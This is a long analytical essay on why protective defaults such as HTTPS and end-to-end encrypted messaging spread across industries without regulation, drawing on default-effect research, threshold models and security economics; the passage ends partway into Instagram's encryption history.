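# When protective defaults spread across an industry without regulation

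## What a protective default is, and why a firm might adopt one unprompted

A protective default is a setting or practice that protects people unless someone acts to remove it. Examples include phones that install security fixes overnight and messaging apps that encrypt every conversation. Governments require many such protections by law, but some became normal across an industry without a legal requirement. Encrypted web pages, for example, went from a minority of pages to nearly all. Other protections began in much the same way but had little effect. The standard example is Do Not Track, a browser setting that sent websites a request not to track the user across the web, which websites ignored.

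Eight cases help explain the difference. Four come from consumer software: encrypted web pages, end-to-end encrypted messaging, automatic updates and Do Not Track. A fifth pairs two industry pledges, on chemical plants and car brakes. The remaining three concern whether AI companies train on people's data unless those people object, whether they test models for dangerous abilities before release, and whether they keep promises to stop when safeguards lag.

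In all these cases, "voluntary" means that no industry-wide law required the protection when firms adopted it, even if the government strongly encouraged it. A reversal is the weakening or removal of a protective default by a firm that had adopted it. Never adopting the default is a separate kind of failure and may well have different causes.

### Settings, routines and promises

People use "default" for three things that work differently. The most familiar is a user setting that the company has switched on or off in advance. An opt-in setting is off until the user turns it on, and an opt-out setting is on until the user turns it off. A company's routine practice, such as a manufacturer testing each product before sale, is also a default because it happens unless someone inside the company stops it, but customers can't turn it off. The third is a public promise about what a company will do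 if some condition arises.

Outsiders can check settings, testing practices and promises to very different degrees. Anyone with a copy of an app can look at its settings and see a change on the day the company makes it. A company can cut a month of testing to a week and nobody outside will know unless it publishes what it did. A promise is public, but it may require nothing of the company until a certain condition arises, so a long unbroken record can simply mean that the condition hasn't arisen yet. A company that signs a promise has therefore done less than one that changes a setting for all its users, even if both describe themselves as "adopting" a protection.

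### How far defaults move people

Research on default effects mostly concerns individual choices, so it bears most directly on user settings. Its best-known example is organ donation, where the state picks the default. The behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared eleven European countries in 2003. In the seven that presumed consent, an average of 98% of people had not opted out (recounted in Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024, *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*). In the four that required people to sign up, about 15% had done so.

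Most defaults do less than that. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets from 55 studies, with 73,675 participants, each comparing an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. The opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points where the choice was a plain yes or no. Results varied widely, with 46 significantly positive, ten showing no significant effect and two significantly negative. Defaults worked better when people seemed likely to read them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. The effort of switching did not predict the size of the effect, but few of the studies varied it, and the team relied on two raters' judgements of how each design would have affected people's thinking.

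Some researchers doubt the whole literature on "nudges", the light-touch interventions that include defaults. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed 447 results and concluded that the average effect vanishes after accounting for unpublished failures. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the inference because the model that estimates an average near zero also estimates large variation around it, so many of the individual effects can be real. Estimates for defaults alone hold up better. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives an average of 0.58 standard deviations across 14 effects, though with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00, and when Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for missing studies, the ones that seemed to be missing had larger effects. A sizeable average effect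 for defaults looks fairly safe, but the effect of any one setting is much harder to predict.

Organ donation also shows how a default can register more donors without doing much to increase donations. Dallacker and colleagues followed deceased donation in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, all of which switched from opt-in to opt-out. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the switch, which had no detectable additional effect. Transplants from registered donors still depended on surgeons, transplant centres and the consent of relatives. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by a statistically insignificant 7%, while living donors fell by 29%, apparently in part because people came to believe that the new system had solved the shortage.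 A more favourable review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), still treats presumed consent as one factor among many. Protective defaults should likewise be judged by whether they make people safer, not just by whether they are in place.

### Who pays and who gains

If most users keep whatever setting they get, the firm that chooses it decides for nearly everybody, so its reasons for protecting users matter more than the users' own. Those reasons are often weak because computer security has many externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on someone other than the person deciding. In their 2006 review *The Economics of Information Security*, the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argue that systems tend to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers when they fail. They compare connecting an insecure machine to the internet with polluting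 the air.

The economist Hal Varian gives the example of antivirus software. A sensible consumer might spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping his own hard disk. But around 2000, a typical virus used the infected machine to attack some company's website, and the same consumer had little reason to spend $20 on protecting a stranger. Moore and Anderson (2011) note in *Economics and Internet Security* that computers in a botnet, a network of infected machines under an attacker's control, likewise do most of their harm to others.

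Most buyers cannot tell secure software from insecure software, so they will not pay extra for security, and a developer who spends money on it gets little back. A company has the strongest incentive to neglect security while it is building a platform, because it needs other developers to write programs for the platform and security rules make their work harder.

Liability can change a firm's incentive to protect its customers, sometimes in unexpected ways. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually avoid paying by insisting that their cash machines were secure. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore's explanation is that bank staff grew careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

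Some protections have a further difficulty, which is that they do little for the first firm to adopt them. DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that it has the genuine address for a website, and S-BGP, a scheme to secure the route announcements that networks send one another, are both of this type. Moore and Anderson wrote in 2011 that neither had achieved widespread adoption, because nobody wanted to go first. SSH, for secure remote logins, and IPsec, which encrypts traffic between networks, did spread. A company could use either one internally and benefit at once, whatever other companies did. Fax machines got their start in the same way, between offices of a single firm. (Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter modelled ways past this start-up problem, work that bears most directly on encrypted web pages.)

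### The adoption condition

These considerations fit into one inequality. A firm adopts a protective default, and keeps it, as long as

v + n(x) + g ≥ c(x)

where x is the share of the industry that has already adopted, from 0 to 1, and the other terms are yearly amounts for a single firm:

- v is the firm's own gain, whatever others do: fewer losses from fraud, customers who value the protection, or relief from the suspicion that silence can invite when rivals disclose.
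- n(x) is the network effect, the extra gain that comes as more firms adopt.
- g is the penalty that a gatekeeper imposes on firms that stay out. A gatekeeper is a firm or body that others must go through to reach customers, such as an app store or a large retailer.
- c(x) is the cost, including revenue the firm gives up. It can fall with x as suppliers and shared tools appear. It can also rise, for instance if holdouts pick up the business that adopters turn away, so that staying in costs more as the holdouts' pickings improve.

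A firm's calculation about whether to adopt a protective default doesn't include the benefit to strangers. The people the default protects count only if they are customers who notice it, or if a gatekeeper acts for them.

Suppose an industry has five equal firms and no gatekeeper. In invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, a firm that adopts the default gains v + n(x) = 20 + 60x and pays c(x) = 50 − 10x, where x is the share of firms that have already adopted. The first firm to adopt would gain 20 and pay 50, so no firm adopts, although if all five did, each would gain 80 and pay 40. Gains cover costs only when x ≥ 3/7, so three firms must already have adopted before another wants to. Now suppose an app store penalizes firms without the protection, costing each of them 35 a year. Adopting is then worth 55 to the first firm and still costs 50, so it adopts, and the margin widens with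 each firm that follows. Once all five have adopted, the app store can drop its penalty and no firm will leave.

A reversal could begin from that comfortable position, with the penalty gone, if a new line of business appeared that the default rules out. Giving up that business would add 30 to each firm's cost.

| Firms that have adopted | Gain to a firm without a gatekeeper | Cost at first | Cost after the rise |
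|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| 1 of 5 | 32 | 48 | 78 |
| 2 of 5 | 44 | 46 | 76 |
| 3 of 5 | 56 | 44 | 74 |
| 4 of 5 | 68 | 42 | 72 |
| 5 of 5 | 80 | 40 | 70 |

While all five firms keep the default, each gains 80 and pays 70, so none drops it and an outsider sees no change. But the turning point has moved from 3/7 to 6/7. If one firm then drops the default for its own reasons, such as a new owner, the other four would each gain 68 and pay 72 by keeping it, so they do better to drop it too. If the app store had kept its penalty of 35, they would have stayed.

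In the first version of this industry, before the cost rose, universal adoption and no adoption were both stable. That is typical of such models. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling's main finding about them was that they can have several equilibria.

### Reading a single history

Real firms differ, so each has its own turning point. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), models how such differences affect what a group does. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter uses the example of 100 people in a square who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with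 threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with one participant, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. He also shows that the result does not depend on such evenly spaced thresholds. When thresholds are normally distributed around 25, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the standard deviation grows, then jumps to nearly 100 when it passes roughly 12.2. If each crowd of 100 is drawn at random from a city whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99, more than half of the crowds will produce one rioter or none.

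Granovetter's article did not test this theory on data, and the theory assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed that assumption by letting people occasionally act too early or hold back too long. In simulated groups of 100 near Granovetter's tipping point, only a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone when people followed their thresholds exactly. With a little randomness, all of them did, because someone eventually acted before their threshold was met and kept the cascade going. Groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before. A single industry often has only a handful of firms whose choices matter, so Granovetter's warning probably still largely applies to it.

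Whether a protective default spread is therefore poor evidence of whether the firms cared about protection, since one more willing firm at the right moment might have changed the result. Better evidence comes from the terms of the inequality: whether a gatekeeper threatened a penalty and carried it out, whether costs fell before firms adopted the default or only afterwards, and what firms did when one of these changed.

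Studying defaults that failed helps explain why others succeeded. SSH, IPsec, DNSSEC and S-BGP all answered serious threats, but DNSSEC and S-BGP stalled. Comparing the four suggests that the likely cause of success was the immediate benefit to a lone adopter. Someone who looked only at SSH and IPsec might instead credit good engineering or the seriousness of the threat. Eight cases picked for contrast can't be used to estimate how often voluntary protections succeed, but they can show whether a supposed cause of success was also present in the failures.

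## HTTPS: how encrypted web pages went from a minority to nearly all

When a browser fetches a page over HTTP, the web's original protocol, the page crosses the network as plain text. Anyone who controls part of the route, such as the operator of a café's wifi or an internet provider, can read the page or alter it before it arrives. HTTPS sends the same messages through an encrypted connection. It keeps their content private, lets the browser detect tampering, and confirms that the server belongs to the site in the address bar. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, a 2017 paper by Felt, Barnes and other engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, notes that the protection covers only the network. An eavesdropper may still see the site's name and roughly how much data passes, and HTTPS does not protect against attacks on the site itself.

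A browser confirms a server's identity using a certificate, a small file that ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a public key whose matching private key stays on the server. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers have agreed to trust, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. The browser shows an error if the certificate has expired, names a different site, or comes from an authority it doesn't trust. Browser makers therefore had power over certificate authorities, and through them over websites, long before they used that power to spread encryption.

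### Two decades as a minority practice

Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s to protect card payments and passwords. *Let's Encrypt* (2019), in which Aas, Barnes and colleagues describe how they built a free certificate authority, reports that 55–70% of page loads still used plain HTTP in 2015.

Cost was one reason many sites didn't use HTTPS. In 2015 the five largest authorities that charged for certificates asked an average of $178 a year for a single name and $766 for a certificate covering all of a site's subdomains. The work could deter owners as much as the price. An administrator had to generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the name by hand, sometimes wait days, and then configure the server. Installation alone often took more than an hour, and the whole process had to be repeated about once a year. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers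 were configured correctly, and that about 13% were configured so badly that some visitors couldn't reach the site. Owners let about a fifth of trusted certificates lapse.

Many sites also gained little from HTTPS. A recipe site with no logins had no secrets to keep. An attacker could still insert malicious code into its pages on their way to a reader, but the reader bore that harm, not the site. Browsers also stop a secure page from loading scripts over insecure connections, so a site that depended on advertising had to wait until its advertising suppliers supported HTTPS. In *The encrypted web is coming*, the security researcher Scott Helme said this was probably one of the biggest things holding sites back, and noted that many hosting companies sold HTTPS as a premium extra. In the adoption condition, v was small for most sites and c(x) was high, though c(x) would fall as suppliers adopted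 HTTPS.

The computer scientists Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter analysed this kind of stalemate while it was still going on. In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006), they start from much the same comparison of benefit and cost as the adoption condition, and call the trap in which nobody goes first the bootstrapping problem.

For illustration they borrow a formula in which each new adopter adds less than the one before. The benefit to one user when a share x has adopted is

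B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

and M is the benefit once everyone has adopted. Suppose M is 5 and adoption costs 3, in arbitrary units. Adoption then becomes worthwhile once x reaches (e³ − 1)/(e⁵ − 1), or about 13%. If the cost falls to 1.5, the tipping point drops to about 2.4%. With a benefit that rises in a straight line, the same cut would move it only from 60% to 30%. A subsidy can thus do far more in one kind of network than in another, and nobody had measured which kind the web was.

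Protocols that prove identity have an extra difficulty while only some sites use them. A browser that receives an unencrypted page can't tell whether the site never adopted HTTPS or an attacker has stripped the protection away. Accepting such pages gives up much of the benefit of HTTPS, but rejecting them cuts users off from every site that hasn't switched. That loss is enormous when few sites have adopted HTTPS and small when nearly all have.

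By 2006 Visa and Mastercard had required online merchants to use HTTPS, and merchants and banks had adopted it. But there were fewer than 300,000 server certificates in all, compared with 40 million registered names under .com alone. The card companies had created a large group of adopters, but not enough to reach the tipping point.

### What changed between 2013 and 2018

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents copied by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, that described the bulk collection of internet traffic. The next year the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, classed pervasive monitoring as an attack that protocol designers should resist. At about the same time, the public learned of commercial tampering, such as Verizon's insertion of tracking identifiers into its mobile customers' web traffic. This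 news raised v, a site's own gain, because customers might now think worse of a company that left their traffic readable.

Part of the shift to HTTPS was under way before the Snowden disclosures, which often get credit for starting it. Gmail had made HTTPS its default in January 2010, and the number of sites in a list of the top million that served certificates rose by 23% between 2012 and 2013. Let's Encrypt, the free certificate authority, grew out of two 2012 projects that merged in May 2013, a month before the first Snowden story. The disclosures probably sped up a change that engineers already wanted. In *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, a master's thesis on Let's Encrypt's first year, Aertsen (2016) attributes the delay to technical complexity and adverse economic incentives. Publicity about spying did little to change either for small sites.

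In August 2014 Google announced that its search engine would give HTTPS sites a small advantage in the rankings. This changed g, the gatekeeper's penalty, for any site that wanted visitors from search. Google called the advantage "a very lightweight signal", and Felt and colleagues say only that it encourages adoption "in theory". The announcement may have mattered more as a public sign that the dominant search engine favored HTTPS.

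Let's Encrypt opened to the public on 3 December 2015 and reduced the money and work needed to adopt HTTPS. Its certificates are free, and a program on the site's server does the work an administrator used to do. The program requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge that only someone in control of the domain can meet, such as placing a particular file at a particular address. Once Let's Encrypt has verified the response, it issues the certificate. The program later repeats the process to renew it. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage site owners to automate renewal.

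The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, subsidized certificates cheaply, spending about $3.0 million in 2018. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. Competition among commercial certificate authorities would probably not have had the same effect, since the average price of their single-name certificates was slightly higher in 2019, at about $185, than in 2015.

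Let's Encrypt also had to get browsers to accept its certificates. Browsers rejected certificates from unknown authorities, and buying an established authority's trusted key would have cost an estimated $1–8 million. In October 2014, an existing authority, IdenTrust, agreed to vouch for Let's Encrypt's certificates. In its ten-year retrospective, ISRG (2025) acknowledges that it could not have launched its publicly trusted service without IdenTrust, which had little commercial reason to help. Five sponsors paid the early bills: IdenTrust, Mozilla, Cisco, Akamai and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. One refusal at that stage might have delayed cheap certificates by years.

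Automation also let one company turn on HTTPS for many sites at once. Website builders such as Squarespace and Shopify added Let's Encrypt to their services, which helped Let's Encrypt reach a million certificates a day in September 2018. The hosts made HTTPS the default for these small shops and blogs, whose owners mostly didn't choose it themselves.

Meanwhile browser makers, fearing that network attackers would abuse powerful new features, began to reserve them for secure pages. In April 2016 Chrome stopped letting unencrypted pages ask for a visitor's location. Chrome and Firefox also required HTTPS for service workers, scripts that let a page keep working offline. These restrictions increased g again for sites that wanted the features, but did not affect the recipe site.

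Browsers introduced warnings for the remaining unencrypted sites in stages. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox started warning users on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. Chrome, the world's most popular browser, extended its "Not secure" label in October 2017 to unencrypted pages where a user typed anything, and in July 2018 to all unencrypted pages, including those on recipe sites.

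Google could have labeled unencrypted sites earlier and chose not to. Emily Schechter, a product manager for Chrome security, treated the years of delay as a puzzle in *Inside "MOAR TLS"* (2017), a talk about Google's internal campaign for HTTPS. One concern, which Felt and colleagues describe, was that people who see a warning all day stop noticing it. A browser maker's decision to add a warning therefore depends partly on how many sites already use encryption, because the fewer unencrypted sites remain, the less the warning tries users' patience.

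### What the measurements show

The share of the web that uses HTTPS depends on what one counts. Felt and colleagues describe two people who each search Google and then read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of her page loads are secure. The other uses the back button between results, reloading the secure Google page each time, so 50% of his are. For Chrome on Windows in the United States in February 2017, the strictest count gave 63% of page loads, while a count that included navigation within pages such as Facebook gave 77%.

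| What was counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome page loads | 30–45% in 2015 | 95–99% around 2020, roughly level since |
| Firefox page loads, worldwide | Below 30% at Let's Encrypt's start | About 80% some five years later, level since |
| Web traffic on one Japanese network link | About 20% in January 2014 | About 40% in January 2017 |
| 100 popular sites outside Google, HTTPS by default | 24% in February 2016 | 44% in February 2017 |
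| About a million sites, HTTPS by default | 5% in April 2016 | 10% in February 2017 |

The Chrome figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), a post by Google's Chrome security team, and the Firefox figures come from ISRG. The other rows come from Felt and colleagues, whose table gives 10% for the last figure but whose discussion gives 17%. Firefox's lower plateau may partly reflect which users are counted. In 2017 the released version of Firefox collected data only from the 0.7% of users who opted in, while Chrome collected data from everyone who hadn't opted out.

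The share of pages loaded over HTTPS rose long before most sites had switched. In February 2017, 87% of the hundred most popular sites supported HTTPS in some form, against 51% of the top 100,000 and 40% of the top million. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018), who studied the less popular sites, found that most page visits were secure only because a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS. By 2019 more than a third of the top million sites used free certificates from Let's Encrypt, but it ranked only fourth among certificate authorities by the number of secure connections that test users of Firefox made. Large companies could always afford certificates, so free ones mostly affected small sites.

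Felt and colleagues credit the growth among top sites to public demand and to browser features restricted to secure pages, and the growth among less popular sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms. This is the informed opinion of people who worked on the campaign, but they didn't test it against other explanations. Chrome's later, broader warnings can't explain the first half of the rise, because most desktop browsing was already secure in February 2017, when the warnings covered only password and card pages.

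At that point, Felt and colleagues also forecast that, at then-current rates, top sites would be almost entirely HTTPS within a year and a half and desktop browsing would be largely HTTPS within two years. By 2019, Chrome's figures for HTTPS use were 72–95%, close to what the existing trend would have predicted. These data don't show whether the labels of 2017 and 2018 added little or kept the trend from slowing.

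Adoption also differed between countries, and prices can't explain the differences. In Japan only 36% of page loads in Chrome on Windows were secure in early 2017, compared with 58% in India and 56% in Germany. Felt and colleagues could not account for the gap, but considered old infrastructure, law and attitudes to privacy as possible causes. The gap mattered everywhere because Chrome is one product worldwide, and a warning about insecure pages that was tolerable in Germany would have appeared constantly in Japan.

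### From a label to a question

By 2020 the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS had stopped rising, with a few percent still unencrypted. Much of the remainder came from private addresses, such as a home router's settings page at 192.168.0.1. Millions of routers share that address, so no certificate authority can certify that it belongs to anyone. Excluding private addresses raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux, from 95% to 98% on Windows, and to more than 99% on Android and Mac.

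The remaining unencrypted traffic on public sites was still dangerous, because an attacker needs only one unencrypted page load to redirect a browser to malicious software. Visitors couldn't see many of these loads. For example, a link might point to an old HTTP address that forwarded the visitor to a secure one before any label could appear. Even when people noticed the label, the connection had already exposed their data.

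In 2022 Google added an optional setting, "Always Use Secure Connections", which makes Chrome try HTTPS first and ask permission before falling back to HTTP. In 2025 it tested a version that ignores private addresses, switching it on by default for a small percentage of users. Warnings appeared on well under 3% of page loads. The median user saw fewer than one a week, and a user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Google then announced a schedule a year in advance. The setting would become the default in April 2026 for the more than a billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection mode, and in October, with the release of Chrome 154, for everyone.

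Thompson and colleagues also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads. Many of them could have switched without much difficulty but had never given it attention. The obstacle had been different in 2015, but certificates were now free, so threatening to interrupt visitors from a set date could work by prompting companies to do a task they had neglected.

Chrome 154 was released slightly early, on 22 September 2026, with the warning about unencrypted sites on by default, according to the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 (*「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に*, 2026). On 21 October, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton et al., 2026) announced that Google had extended the protection to all users. Chrome warns people the first time they visit an unencrypted public site, and again only if two weeks pass without another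 visit.

The early results were better than the test had suggested. Nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and under 1% saw three or more, according to Google's figures (Pogorelec 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*). Rates on phones were lower still. Users can turn the warnings off in Chrome's security settings (Oberoi 2026, *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*). Google says Chrome is the first browser to show them by default. Its figures show that the warnings annoy few people, but not how many attacks they prevent, which would be much harder to measure.

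In the invented industry of five firms, the app store could drop its penalty once everyone had adopted. Browser makers instead raised the penalty as holdouts became scarcer, because each increase inconvenienced fewer people. They have also kept raising the standard for sites that already comply. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (December 2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys, a widely used type, as part of a move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Visitors to a site that still relies on such a key will get a full-page warning, so even site owners who did everything right in 2016 may have to act again.

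### The 2006 analysis against the record, and DNSSEC

Ozment and Schechter listed six ways to overcome a bootstrapping problem. They were mainly interested in DNSSEC, which protects the system that translates names like example.com into numeric addresses. The root of that system signs the key for .com, .com signs the key for example.com, and example.com signs its own records. A computer that knows only the root's key can check every link in the chain and reject a forged address.

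The table sets their six methods against what happened with HTTPS and against the measures they reported or proposed for DNSSEC in 2006.

| Method | HTTPS | DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for everyone | Browser warnings, from 2017 | None |
| Requirement for some | Card companies' merchants; US federal sites | US federal agencies |
| Bundling with something users want | Location and offline features | Email authentication; a record telling browsers to insist on HTTPS |
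| Gains within one organisation | Little, since most visitors are outsiders | Staff logins and email keys |
| Coordination | Let's Encrypt's founders and sponsors | Standards bodies and a finance-industry group |
| Subsidy | Free certificates | Free software that the US government paid for |

Ozment and Schechter expected the combination planned for DNSSEC to lead to widespread adoption among those who would benefit, though they were unsure how fast. Five years later, Moore and Anderson still found no widespread adoption. Trammell (2018), in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, still described optional security protocols as hard to deploy, and partly blamed the base-rate fallacy. Suppose that one name lookup in a thousand fails a security check because of a configuration mistake, and one in a million fails because of an attack. Software that rejects every failure then blocks about a thousand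 legitimate lookups for each attack it stops, and its users will want the check switched off.

DNSSEC also offered little to the companies that had to act first. The operators of top-level domains faced two to three times as much bandwidth use, for what one of the standard's developers called "no obvious immediate benefits". DNSSEC protects people only when a name is signed and their software checks the signature. HTTPS had a similar problem, but a site that adopted it alone could at least encrypt its own visitors' traffic.

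The most visible difference is that no major browser penalized sites for leaving their domain names unsigned. Ozment and Schechter had ruled out a universal requirement because no government could impose one outside its own borders, and they did not foresee that a browser maker could. Chrome's warnings apply in every country, and Google can introduce them through silent updates. A warning also works without the website's cooperation, which the Do Not Track signal required.

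The comparison is imperfect because the spread of HTTPS itself made DNSSEC less valuable. If an attacker forges the address of a bank that uses HTTPS, the victim's browser shows an error because the server it reaches can't produce the bank's certificate. Site owners who already had that protection had less reason to sign their domain names too, and browser makers had less reason to require it. Enforcement probably explains much of the difference in adoption between the two protocols, but DNSSEC would have been harder to promote even with a browser's backing.

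In 2006, Ozment and Schechter wrote that the benefits of HTTPS would remain incomplete as long as browsers tried HTTP first, and Chrome changed its default for that reason twenty years later. They had hoped that DNSSEC would carry a signed record telling browsers which sites to reach only over HTTPS. Engineers found a way to do this without DNSSEC. A site can send an instruction, called HSTS, that the browser remembers for later visits, and browsers also ship with a built-in list of such sites. In February 2017, only 3% of the top million sites sent the instruction, and 0.3% were on the list. Because each site had to opt in, most of the web remained unprotected until Chrome changed its default.

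### How much did governments help?

The adoption of HTTPS was not entirely voluntary. In 2015 the White House Office of Management and Budget ordered federal agencies to use it on their public websites, and Felt and colleagues list the order among the efforts that promoted HTTPS. The order guaranteed demand for secure hosting from a large customer and gave engineers elsewhere a precedent to show their managers. Ozment and Schechter include partial requirements of this kind among the methods they recommend.

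But the order didn't apply to private websites or to any sites outside the United States. Chrome users in India and Mexico were only five or six percentage points behind Americans on Windows in HTTPS use by early 2017. The card companies' rules had covered far more commercially important sites for a decade without starting a general shift. DNSSEC is a closer comparison, because the White House also required federal agencies to adopt it, in 2008, and the rest of the internet didn't follow. The 2015 order may have sped up HTTPS adoption slightly, but on its own it would probably have secured government websites and little else.

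Governments may have done more to spread HTTPS through surveillance than through regulation. Snowden's revelations gave companies a reason to encrypt traffic, partly to protect it from the government itself, although no agency had ordered them to.

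## End-to-end encryption: default on WhatsApp, removed from Instagram

HTTPS protects a message only on its way to a company's server. Once it arrives, the company can read it, search it or hand it to police who bring a warrant. End-to-end encryption also prevents the company from reading the message, because only the devices of the people in the conversation hold the keys. A messaging company therefore gives up more by adopting it than by adopting HTTPS, since it can no longer read what its users write or do any moderation or advertising that depends on reading it.

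### How a server delivers messages it cannot read

When someone installs an encrypted messaging app, the app generates a pair of matching numbers on the phone, a private key and a public key. The private key never leaves the phone. The app uploads the public key to the company's server, which gives it to anyone who wants to write to that person. When Ana first writes to Ben, her phone combines his public key with her private key, and his phone combines her public key with his private key. Both phones arrive at the same secret number, which the server can't calculate from the public keys alone.

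Small numbers show why this works. Suppose everyone, including eavesdroppers, knows 5 and 23. Ana's private key is 6, so her phone calculates 5⁶, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, which is 8. Ben's private key is 7, and his remainder is 17. Ana's phone then calculates 17⁶ and Ben's calculates 8⁷. Both leave a remainder of 12 when divided by 23, because both amount to 5 raised to the power 6 × 7. An eavesdropper who saw only 8 and 17 would have to find a private key by trial. That takes seconds here, but real apps use numbers about 77 digits long and a related kind of arithmetic, so no existing computer could complete the search.

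Ana's phone encrypts her message with the shared secret and sends it to the server. The server holds it until Ben's phone comes online and can decrypt it. WhatsApp and several other apps use the Signal protocol, a free design from the makers of the messaging app Signal. The protocol changes the key with every message, so someone who steals today's key can't decrypt last month's messages.

The server still has to know where to deliver each message, so the company learns who writes to whom and when. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns that a chat backed up to the cloud may be unencrypted unless the user has turned on further protection. Anyone in the chat can also pass a message on. Instagram's help text, reproduced in *End-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram will no longer be supported*, told users they could still choose to share encrypted messages with Meta, Instagram's owner,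 when reporting someone.

Users must also trust the company in two ways. Its server distributes the public keys, so a dishonest company could send a user its own key in place of her contact's and read everything she sends. Users can rule this out by comparing a code in the app, though probably few do. The company also writes the app and could remove the encryption in a later update.

### One company, both ends

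Apple launched iMessage in 2011 with end-to-end encryption on for everyone. WhatsApp began adding the Signal protocol in November 2014 and finished in April 2016, when it had about a billion users. The rollout took 17 months, while the web took more than two decades to go from the first HTTPS pages to Chrome's warning on every unencrypted public site.

WhatsApp had no bootstrapping problem because it wrote the app on both phones and ran the server between them. It could send the new code to everyone, wait until nearly all phones had it, and then stop supporting old versions. It didn't need other firms to agree or users to opt in. Because its decision covered the whole network, WhatsApp only had to weigh the benefits and drawbacks to itself.

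Meta took longer to encrypt Messenger, its other large chat service. It began switching users to encryption by default in December 2023. In April 2026, the Global Encryption Coalition (2026), an alliance of more than 500 organisations and experts that promotes encryption, still described the work as under way. The Coalition credits Meta with bearing significant expense and resisting government pressure. Meta has to rebuild features that rely on a server reading messages, such as link previews, so that they run on the phone.

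Apple encrypted messages by default only between its own products. A text from an iPhone to an Android phone went as an SMS, which carriers can read. In 2023, after pressure from Google and European regulators, Apple said it would support RCS, the successor to SMS, and it did so in 2024 (Information Age, *Optus, Vodafone users miss out as Telstra launches RCS*, 2026). Google Messages had already offered encryption between Android phones for years (Weber, *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today*, 2026). Encryption between the two systems needed a shared standard, which the GSM Association, the mobile operators' trade body, provided. On 11 May 2026, Apple and Google began rolling out this cross-platform encryption, on by default (Apple, *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta*, 2026).

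An RCS conversation can still be encrypted only if every participant's carrier supports it, according to Apple's *What is the difference between iMessage, RCS, and SMS/MMS?* If carriers with 80% of a country's customers supported encryption, and people chatted at random, 64% of two-person conversations could be encrypted, but only about 33% of five-person groups. The big three American carriers supported encryption from the first day, according to Engadget's *iOS end-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling today in beta*. Japan's three had joined them by September, according to ケータイ Watch's *携帯3社がAndroidとiPhone間の「RCS」対応、暗号化も グーグルが案内* (2026). In Australia, Telstra began wider RCS support only on 16 November, with iPhones due to follow in December, and neither Optus nor Vodafone had committed to RCS.

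MacRumors' *End-to-End Encrypted RCS Messages Referenced in Latest iOS 26.3 Beta* (2026) describes a setting that lets carriers turn RCS encryption on or off, and notes that some countries' rules can forbid it. RCS therefore looks more like the web than like WhatsApp. Its advantage over the web is that Apple and Google make the messaging apps on most phones, so once a carrier is ready, its customers don't need to do anything.

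### Instagram's option and its removal

In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of what is now Meta, predicted that communication would "increasingly shift to private, encrypted services". The company began testing end-to-end encryption in Instagram's direct messages in 2021, according to Slashdot's *Instagram Discontinues End-To-End Encryption For DMs*. In a 2022 white paper, it promised end-to-end encryption "by default across Messenger and Instagram DMs", a promise that EFF later quoted back to the company.

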